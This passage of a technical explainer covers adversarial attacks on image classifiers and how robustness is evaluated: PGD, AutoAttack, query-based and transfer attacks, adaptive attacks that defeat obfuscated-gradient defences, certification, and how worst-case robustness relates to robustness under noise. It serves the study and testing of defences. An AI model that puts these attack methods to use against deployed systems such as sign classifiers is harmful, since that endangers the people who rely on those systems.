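| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2 | +0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| 5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

At first, brightening either pixel lowers the lead, so PGD brightens both. After that step, because of the $40ab$ term, brightening the second pixel raises the lead, so PGD starts to darken it. In step 3 the first pixel would reach +0.12, but the projection brings it back to +0.10. The model now outputs "80". The fast gradient sign method would have moved both pixels to +0.10 in a single step and found no failure, because the lead there is still 0.30.

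This model is simple enough to solve exactly, which shows that the nearest failure is at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.072 and that PGD found the worst change within 0.1. Real networks have thousands of inputs and a very uneven loss, so PGD can stop at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest within the limit. Testers therefore run it several times from random starting points.

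Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that a few isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

### What AutoAttack adds

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that PGD can fail for more ordinary reasons, including a badly chosen step size and the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying the two-pixel model's scores by 1,000 would leave all its decisions unchanged but raise the starting lead of "50" from 0.5 to 500. A computer using 32-bit numbers would then round the probability of "50" to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD would never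 move from its starting point.

Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, sets the step size itself. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. They also introduced a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

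$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score for the correct label, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

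AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using DLR loss to target nine wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

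Testing with several attacks greatly lowers the measured robustness of some models. One defended CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% when the attack used the DLR loss instead. Another kept between 20.44% and 79.28% against the individual attacks, but 18.50% when each image had to withstand all four, because the attacks succeeded on different images.

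Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD.

### Attacking with less access

PGD requires access to the model's parameters, known as white-box access. An attacker who can only send in images and read the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. In the two-pixel example, brightening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the lead from 0.50 to 0.45, which gives a slope of −5. Repeating this for every pixel of a grey 32 by 32 image takes over 1,000 queries for one gradient. Square Attack doesn't estimate the gradient, but tries random changes and keeps those that lower the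 lead.

Paul and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack, which works even on systems that return only their final label. It starts from a random image that the model labels differently from the seed image, then repeatedly halves the line between the two to find where the label changes. Ten halvings locate that boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. The attack then moves along the boundary in random steps, looking for points closer to the seed. It can take millions of queries per image, but later methods need only about a thousand on MNIST.

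An attacker may not need to query the target model. Szegedy's team found that an adversarial example for one model often works on another model trained for the same task. The attacker can therefore train a substitute, run PGD on it, and use the resulting images against the target.

Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker has less access to the model. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, and over 64% against attacks without full access. Published evaluations normally assume white-box access so that a good score doesn't depend on keeping the model secret.

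### Scores and current results

The most common score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly even after the attack. Suppose the sign classifier labels 970 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack succeeds on 582 of those. Robust accuracy is then 38.8%, because 388 photographs are still labelled correctly. The attack's success rate is 60% as a share of the correctly labelled photographs, or 58.2% as a share of all photographs, so testers have to state which they used.

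Mean distance to failure and robust accuracy can rank models differently. Suppose one model's nearest failures on four images are all at a distance of 7/255, and another's are at 1/255, 1/255, 9/255 and 9/255. The first model has the larger mean distance, 7/255 against 5/255, but when perturbations of up to 8/255 are allowed, its robust accuracy is zero and the second model's is 50%. Paul and colleagues also describe a relative version of the mean, which divides each distance by the size of the original input.

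RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found with other attacks. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at $L_\infty = 8/255$ had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unchanged images. A model without defences scored 94.78% on unchanged images and 0% under attack. The leading model for CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

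The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Like most models near the top, it owes its robustness to adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a search for the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

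$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr]$$

Their own model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. Bartoldson's team reached 73.71% with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. Making networks and datasets even larger may not solve the problem, since the scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits* predict that the robust accuracy of current methods will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

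Robustness also reduces accuracy on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 of the defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture, and the defended ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on these images on average. None of the 98 defended models in that category was published after 2024, so the ranking may miss newer methods.

### What a failed attack leaves open

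A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness. If the model reads an altered 50 speed-limit sign as "80", anyone can measure the alteration, confirm that the sign still shows 50, and run the model to reproduce the error. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular loss, step size and starting points, found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower the measured value.

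Certification works from the other side, by proving that no allowed change causes a failure. In the two-pixel example, one way is to take the worst value of each term in the formula for $m$. If neither pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$m\ \ge\ 0.5-5\varepsilon-\varepsilon-40\varepsilon^2$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the right-hand side is 0.10, so the model is right for every allowed change, including untested ones. At $\varepsilon=0.07$ it is −0.12, so the certificate fails, which is as inconclusive as a failed attack. The model is still safe there, because its nearest failure is at 0.072. The right-hand side is negative because it assumes that all the terms take their worst values at once, which they can't.

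Testers can combine attacks and proofs to set upper and lower bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so no future attack within the same perturbation limits can lower it by more than another 0.4 points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly, less than half the leader's figure. The leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack has no such proof.

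Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the image below a certain size can overturn it. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, mention the method as a defence that uses randomness to obtain certified guarantees.

A certificate applies only to the changes it specifies. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which alters an image by more than the certified distance, but in ways people can't see. The model mislabels the new image, and the certification method then issues a certificate for the wrong label. Verification software can also have faults. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

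A certificate for one photograph also doesn't cover other photographs. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) define adversarial risk as the probability that a model fails somewhere in the allowed region of a new case. They calculate upper and lower bounds on this risk from the training data alone, assuming only that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the outputs don't bunch at particular values. The bounds apply to support vector regression, a simpler type of model than a deep network, and to other methods based on similar optimisation.

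### Defences that fell to fitted attacks

Defences have often survived standard attacks only because they disrupted the search for perturbations that fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without proofs of robustness from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or misleading, and attacks designed to work around such gradients could get past them.

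The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can obscure the gradient that an attack relies on. The defence can make the gradient incorrect or non-existent, add randomness that changes it from one run to the next, or pass the image through so many stages that the gradient explodes or vanishes.

Suppose the two-pixel model first rounds each brightness to one decimal place. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. A tester who knows about the rounding can run the real model but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. PGD then reaches pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4. Rounding leaves these values unchanged and the model still outputs "80", so the defence had stopped PGD without removing the failure.

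Researchers began testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to fit them to each defence by hand.

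AutoAttack therefore has blind spots of its own. RobustBench lists several models for which a fitted or more persistent attack did better:

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading model | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| MeanSparse, added to an earlier model | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
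| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images transferred from the model it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |

MeanSparse, which filters out small variations inside the network, is the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which uses only AutoAttack. It is second on RobustBench, which ranks models by their lowest known accuracy. In Croce and Hein's earlier tests, Square Attack did better against k-Winners-Take-All than either form of Auto-PGD. Square Attack uses less information than Auto-PGD and should not normally do better, so this result is a common warning sign of misleading gradients.

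Researchers often check a defence for five signs of gradient obfuscation. These signs are useful, but a defence that shows none of them may still obfuscate gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case and so can't serve as a conclusive test.

Defences with random components need especially careful testing, because the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. One example is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Talluri describes how earlier tests of this defence used incorrect gradients and too few random runs, and how its apparent robustness collapsed once both were corrected.

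Habibi and colleagues tested their own randomised CIFAR-10 model using gradients averaged over 20 runs, as well as Square Attack, transferred images and PGD with increasing numbers of steps. The model kept 76.63% accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack. This is higher than the RobustBench leader's figure, but they caution against comparing the two because the test procedures differ. Language models and their safeguards also need to be tested with attacks fitted to the defence.

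### Real attackers and changes larger than 8/255

Real attackers have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. The sticker described at the start changed 40 pixels by 0.8, about 25 times that limit. Even the change made by the thin fog was over three times the limit. Talluri argues that real attackers combine several kinds of change, such as shifting an image, compressing it and altering its content. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

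RobustBench answers this objection by citing research in which training for robustness to small perturbations also helped with other things, including unfamiliar perturbations and learning new tasks. The small limit also keeps the tests valid. A 50 sign still shows 50 after changes of 8/255, so nobody needs to recheck the label, whereas larger changes can alter the correct answer.

The objection still holds for deployed systems, because a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 doesn't measure how well a carmaker's classifier will handle stickers. But the carmaker can ask the same worst-case questions about stickers by defining $S$, the set of allowed perturbations, as every sticker below a certain size and searching that set instead. Mądry and colleagues regarded broader measures of visual similarity as an important direction for future work.

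### Can a fixed set of attacks stay up to date?

AutoAttack dates from 2020, and developers have had years to adjust their defences to it, deliberately or not. Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. That count doesn't show how large the margins were, and some later improvements have been tiny. For example, MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 model from 42.67% to 42.66%.

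Older results have also held up well for ordinary networks with adversarial training. In 2020, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the model by Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, and RobustBench still listed no lower figure for that model in April 2026. This is only moderate evidence, since the listed figure doesn't change unless someone attacks the model again and submits the result.

RobustBench flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and accepts results from new or adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence rather than a definitive one, which seems the right use for it. A developer whose model rounds its inputs, adds randomness or otherwise interferes with gradients still needs an attack designed for that model.

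## Why passing one kind of test does not imply passing the other

An attack and a noise test can give opposite results on the same set of changed images, because the attack searches for a single failure in the set, while the noise test measures how common failures are.

### How often, and whether at all

Suppose a tester takes one photograph of a 50 sign and allows every pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Drawing some of these changes at random and counting the failures gives an estimate of probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's answer stays right under random perturbation from a stated distribution. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark PRBench measures it, define it for a seed $t$ with correct label $y$ as an average:

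$$PR(t,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Pr(\cdot\mid t)}\bigl[I\{M(t+\delta)=y\}\bigr]$$

Here $\delta$ is the random change, whose size never exceeds the radius $\gamma$, and $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The distribution $Pr$ can depend on the seed, since a camera may produce more noise in a dark picture than in a bright one. Replacing the average with a minimum gives adversarial robustness around the same seed:

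$$AR(t,\gamma)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} I\{M(t+\delta)=y\}$$

This is 1 if the model is right for every allowed change and 0 if it is wrong for even one.

The two-pixel classifier that PGD defeated is simple enough that we can calculate both its adversarial and its probabilistic robustness. Its lead for "50" was $m = 0.5 - 5a - b + 40ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the first and second pixels, each limited to 0.1 in either direction. PGD found a failure, so the adversarial robustness is 0. But the failures cover only 5% of the allowed square, in the corner where the first pixel gets brighter by more than 0.067 and the second gets darker, so the probabilistic robustness under uniform noise is 0.95. With a limit of 0.07 there are no failures, and both measures are 1.

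Nobody can measure the failing region of a real network this way, so testers estimate it by sampling. Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random changes per image. If a model fails on one change in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no failures. Even a sample with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Estimating much rarer failures takes specialised sampling methods.

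Zhao associates adversarial robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety, where it may be enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level rather than eliminate it.

### Distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to risk

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance from an input to the nearest failure is not a general measure of how fragile the prediction is. Their example is an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different details would have led to the same result. Since the insurer may not know the right answer, Scher and Trügler count how often random errors change the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

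Their simplest counterexample is a rule that accepts an applicant only if two numbers both exceed their thresholds. Suppose both numbers carry independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. Three accepted applicants would then have these chances of losing their acceptance by accident:

| Applicant | Margin on first number | Margin on second number | Distance to nearest rejection | Chance that errors change the answer |
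|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Very large | 1.0 | 15.9% |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.2% |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 21.7% |

A and B are equally far from rejection, but B can fail in two ways. C is further from rejection than A but has a higher risk, so ranking by distance puts A and C in the wrong order.

The direction of the errors matters too. If the boundary is a straight line at distance 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 perpendicular to the line change the answer 2.3% of the time, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 change it 30.9% of the time. Errors parallel to the line never change it. A and B would still rate as equal if the distance measure also accounted for how probable the nearest failure is. Distance ranks predictions correctly when the boundary is flat and the errors are the same for every input and in every direction.

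Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on two trained models: a small random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) for classifying iris flowers, and a neural network for radar readings of 32 numbers each. They drew 10,000 random perturbations around every test point. For both models, the two measures gave partly different rankings of the points. The rankings agreed best at one noise level, which depended on the classifier, so there is no reason to expect the noise in a real application to match it.

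Their most realistic example is a network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. Its inputs are ten weather variables from a data set that also estimates, for each hour, how uncertain those variables are and how their errors are correlated. For many hours, the errors were almost certain to leave the prediction unchanged, and the probability of this was never below 50%. Distances to the nearest failure could not have shown this. The 50% result is less impressive than it sounds, because with a flat boundary and errors centred on the input, at least half of the errors always leave the prediction unchanged.

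Sampling is unnecessary for models built from decision trees. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, use the trees' thresholds to divide the input space into boxes, each with a single label, and add up the probability of the boxes that share the input's label. They also point out that one adversarial example very close to an input can dominate a distance-based score, no matter how unlikely that example is to occur.

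Sampling works for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, unless failures are very rare, because the error of a sampled percentage depends on the number of samples and not on the number of pixels. Scher and Trügler seem too pessimistic in expecting their sampling method to break down for such inputs. It's much harder to know which distribution to sample from.

### The same models under noise and under attack

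PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests 229 models trained on seven image data sets against both noise and attacks. One of them, a fairly small image network called ResNet-18, labels 94.85% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training. AutoAttack, at the usual limit of 8/255, reduces this to 0%. Under uniform random noise with a radius of 0.03, which is nearly the same limit, the model keeps 97.64% of its correct answers. Every image therefore has some small change that makes the model fail, but random noise rarely produces one. For 89.8% of the images the model first labelled correctly, the label stayed correct in at least 99 of 100 random draws.

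Adversarial training with PGD raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34% and the noise score to 99.63%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods that target noise.

But accuracy on unchanged images falls to 83.83%, and the noise score doesn't reflect this because it only counts images that the model labelled correctly to begin with. Multiplying the noise score by the accuracy on unchanged images gives a fairer estimate of how often each model is right under noise:

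| Training of ResNet-18 | No noise | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

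(KL-PGD is a variant that picks training images by how much they shift the model's output probabilities.)

Which model is better depends on the expected noise and the architecture. At a radius of 0.03, ordinary training scores about nine points higher than PGD training, but at 0.12 it scores 35 points lower. With ViT-L, a much larger network pretrained on other images, ordinary training still scores slightly higher at 0.12 (86.7% versus 85.6%).

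These products are a little too low because they leave out images that a model mislabels at first but labels correctly once the tester adds noise. The correction can't exceed the model's original error rate, which is 5.2 points for ordinary training and 16.2 for PGD training. At 0.12, the ordinary model would be far behind the PGD-trained model even with the full correction. At 0.03, the PGD-trained model would catch up only if noise fixed more than half of its errors, which is hard to believe.

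The table also weakens the claim that adversarial training automatically provides robustness to noise. Training with Gaussian noise gives better results than either form of adversarial training at the three smaller radii, and only KL-PGD beats it at 0.12. Someone who expects moderate noise and no attackers therefore has a good reason to train on noise. That would be a bad choice if the model were attacked, since the network trained on uniform noise has a noise score of 99.12% at radius 0.03 but scores 0% under AutoAttack.

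### "Adversarial testing is stricter, so it covers ordinary use"

This argument starts from something true. The minimum of a set of numbers can't exceed their average, so adversarial robustness can't exceed probabilistic robustness if the noise stays within the attack's limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove this along with a useful middle term:

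$$AR \le NPPR \le PR$$

NPPR, which is meant for testers who don't know which noise to expect, is the lowest probabilistic robustness under any noise distribution in a chosen class. With changes of up to 16/255, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 97.2% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 64.9% under the most damaging distribution that the NPPR algorithm learned, and 0% under AutoAttack.

If someone proves that a model has a robust accuracy of 90%, the model will be right at least 90% of the time on images like those in the test, under any noise within the limit. A failed attack doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't prove the model's robust accuracy.

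A bigger problem is that ordinary conditions often exceed the attack's limits. The thin fog described earlier did, and rotation exceeds them by more. If a camera tilts by 5 degrees, a point at the edge of a 32-pixel-wide picture moves by about 1.4 pixels. Some pixels along the border between a black digit and a white background then change by almost the full brightness range, although anyone can still read the sign. Zhao lists studies that measure probabilistic robustness to rotation and translation directly. Signs in a new country aren't small changes to any photograph in the test set, so no distance limit around those photographs will cover them.

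The argument fails when people use it to choose between models, because the model with the higher guaranteed minimum can have the lower average in ordinary use. In PRBench, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 46.34% under AutoAttack and the comparison model scores 0%, but under mild noise the PGD-trained model scores 83.5% and the comparison model scores 92.6%.

### Does adversarial training help outside its limits?

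Training a model to withstand attacks might still make it better at handling fog, blur or a new hospital's scanner, even though the attacks looked nothing like these. The evidence is mixed.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues on Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions. Its average score was higher than an ordinary model's, with particularly large gains on blurred images, but it did much worse on fog and contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, it labelled 55.3% of images correctly, against 85.7% for the ordinary model. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a model ignore small differences in brightness, which are most of what remains in a foggy image. Models trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness.

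Ordinary image processing can also greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images labelled 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% when it received the same images as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

The newest evidence in favour comes from medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five sets of small medical images, with and without adversarial training at a limit of 4/255. They then tested them on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and compression. The figures are accuracies averaged over the classes:

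| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retina scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retina scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training improved performance on corrupted images for every data set except pneumonia. Whether that is worth the lower accuracy on clean images depends on the operational profile. For the tissue slides, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 37% of the slides are corrupted. A laboratory with well-maintained microscopes would probably have a smaller share of corrupted slides than that. For the retina scans, the break-even point is about 24%.

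Mouton and colleagues also tested an explanation for the trade-off. They altered training images very slightly until an ordinary network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then treated that label as correct. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. Yet a new network trained on them scored 59.24% on genuine tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. Ordinary networks therefore learn faint patterns that predict the correct answer but that a tiny change can reverse. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on these patterns, which lowers its accuracy on clean images but helps when corruption destroys the patterns.

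They tested only artificial corruptions and used no images from a different hospital, an important limitation that they acknowledge. They also didn't try the obvious alternative of training on the corruptions themselves, which might have closed much of the performance gap.

Natural shifts can involve a different kind of mistake. Suppose most training photographs of signs for a speed limit of 50 show buildings in the background, and the model partly relies on the buildings. It might be right on 98% of the signs with buildings behind them and 40% of the rest. If 95% of the test photographs have buildings in the background, accuracy is 95.1%, but on country roads, where half of the photographs have them, it drops to 69%.

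In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied whether adversarial perturbations in the training data increase or reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature. Earlier research had found that adversarial training often increases it. In their analysis of a simplified model, the effect depends on how strongly the misleading feature correlates with the label and how easy each feature is to learn. When the correlation is moderate, perturbations with an $L_\infty$ limit reduce the reliance in many cases. When it is very strong, they help only if the genuine feature is easier to learn. The experiments used artificial data that matched the theory, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not which is more common in practice.

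*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit for recordings of birds. But the carmaker can't infer from results on bird calls and tissue slides how a road-sign classifier will cope with haze, and would learn more by testing the classifier on hazy images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a suitable data set, CURE-TSR, which contains images of street signs in snow, rain and haze, with each condition graded from 0 to 5 by severity.

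### "Ordinary use shows no failures, so attacks will fail"

If a company cites years of trouble-free operation as evidence that its model is secure, it assumes that any failure an attacker could exploit would already have occurred by chance.

If one sticker design in a million fools a traffic sign classifier, a test of 10,000 random designs has a 99% chance of missing it. Even three million random designs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one design in a million fools the classifier. An attacker who can follow the classifier's gradient, rather than sampling at random, may need only a few dozen steps to find a design that does.

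Conventional software has the same problem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a 1984 study in which about a third of the bugs in some systems would take 5,000 years of everyday use to appear. They conclude that a team working on reliability with a limited budget should look for more common failures first, which is reasonable only if nobody is deliberately looking for the rare ones.

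The inference from operational to adversarial robustness would work if the failure rate were exactly zero and ordinary use could reach every input available to the attacker. Any remaining failures would then have zero volume in the input space. But no finite test can establish that the rate is exactly zero, and ordinary use rarely covers everything an attacker could send.

### How a small error rate under noise reveals nearby failures

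Ford and colleagues make the strongest case for a link between the two kinds of robustness. They start with a flat decision boundary. Suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of an input, and the model fails on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies. The distance from the original input to the boundary is then

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

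where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the typical length of the noise is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54$. The nearest failure is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

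This is because only movement towards the decision boundary can change the model's prediction. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker puts the whole change into the direction that leads to the boundary. With three coordinates instead of 3,072, the typical noise would have a length of only 0.17, and the attacker would have no such advantage.

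Lowering the error rate under noise adds little protection against an attacker. A 10,000-fold reduction, to one failure in a million, only roughly doubles the distance to the boundary, to 0.48.

The same reasoning makes the PRBench result less surprising. Suppose a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 coordinates, and uniform noise of up to 8 brightness steps per coordinate causes a failure once in a million draws. An attacker can then cross the boundary by changing each coordinate by about 0.4 of a step, well below the 8 steps AutoAttack is allowed.

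Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked several on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level at which each network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula gives a rough estimate of the distance but can't guarantee that no error is closer.

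They also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate under Gaussian noise is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure}\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. For any model with the 1% error rate in the example, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of a failure. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier found a related bound for one simple data set.

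The theorem doesn't limit how far the original, clean image can be from the nearest failure. For example, a model could be right everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would fall outside this sphere, and a typical copy would be about 0.16 from a failure, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.7 from the nearest one. Real networks don't seem to behave like this, but only experiments can show that.

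This link is a problem for the company with the trouble-free record. Even a low error rate under noise suggests that an attacker can cause an error with a small change to the input. If the model also makes errors on foggy or blurred pictures, an attacker may be able to send such pictures instead of using an algorithm to find errors.

Testing under Gaussian noise is also a simple check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only obstructed the gradient, and none reduced errors under this noise. The defences' developers could have noticed the problem without designing a special attack. Failing the check doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because an adversarially trained MNIST model became more robust to small attacks without improving under noise. Passing is even weaker evidence that a defence works, as the network trained on uniform noise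 shows.

### When attackers are part of ordinary use

Spam filters and fraud detectors receive inputs every day from people trying to get past them, so an operational profile that leaves out attackers would be wrong for these systems. Including attackers is difficult because they react to the model.

Suppose 2% of spam messages hide their text inside pictures. A spam filter misses 90% of those and 1% of other spam, so it misses 2.8% of spam overall. Spammers then notice that the picture messages get through and send more of them. Once these make up half of all spam, the filter misses 45.5% of spam, even though its miss rate for each kind of message has not changed.

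Fog can also become more common, but it doesn't do so because a classifier handles it badly. With spam, the weights themselves depend on the model:

$$\lambda(M)=\sum_i Op_i(M)\,\lambda_i(M)$$

This problem affects even a simple comparison of an old spam filter with a new one. The recorded messages come from spammers who had adjusted to the old filter, so the new one will probably perform better on them than it will a few weeks after its release.

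Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious attackers from their work on operational adversarial examples because it is hard to predict attackers' behaviour with a distribution over inputs. A tester could instead consider every distribution that attackers might produce and take the worst. Wang and colleagues, who introduced NPPR, prove that if the tester excludes no distribution within the limits, the result equals adversarial robustness, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on inputs where the model fails. Testing with a profile for attackers who have complete knowledge and freedom is therefore equivalent to adversarial testing.

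Most spammers pay for every attempt, may learn only whether a message arrived, and need the message to still sell something. A restricted class of distributions could in principle represent these limits, but NPPR is meant for noise and unsophisticated attackers, not attackers who plan ahead. Wang and colleagues also mention research that treats the problem as a game in which the attacker and the classifier both choose at random among several strategies. Solving such a game can produce a distribution of attacks, but that distribution is derived from assumptions about the attacker's goals and abilities, not from a count of past messages.

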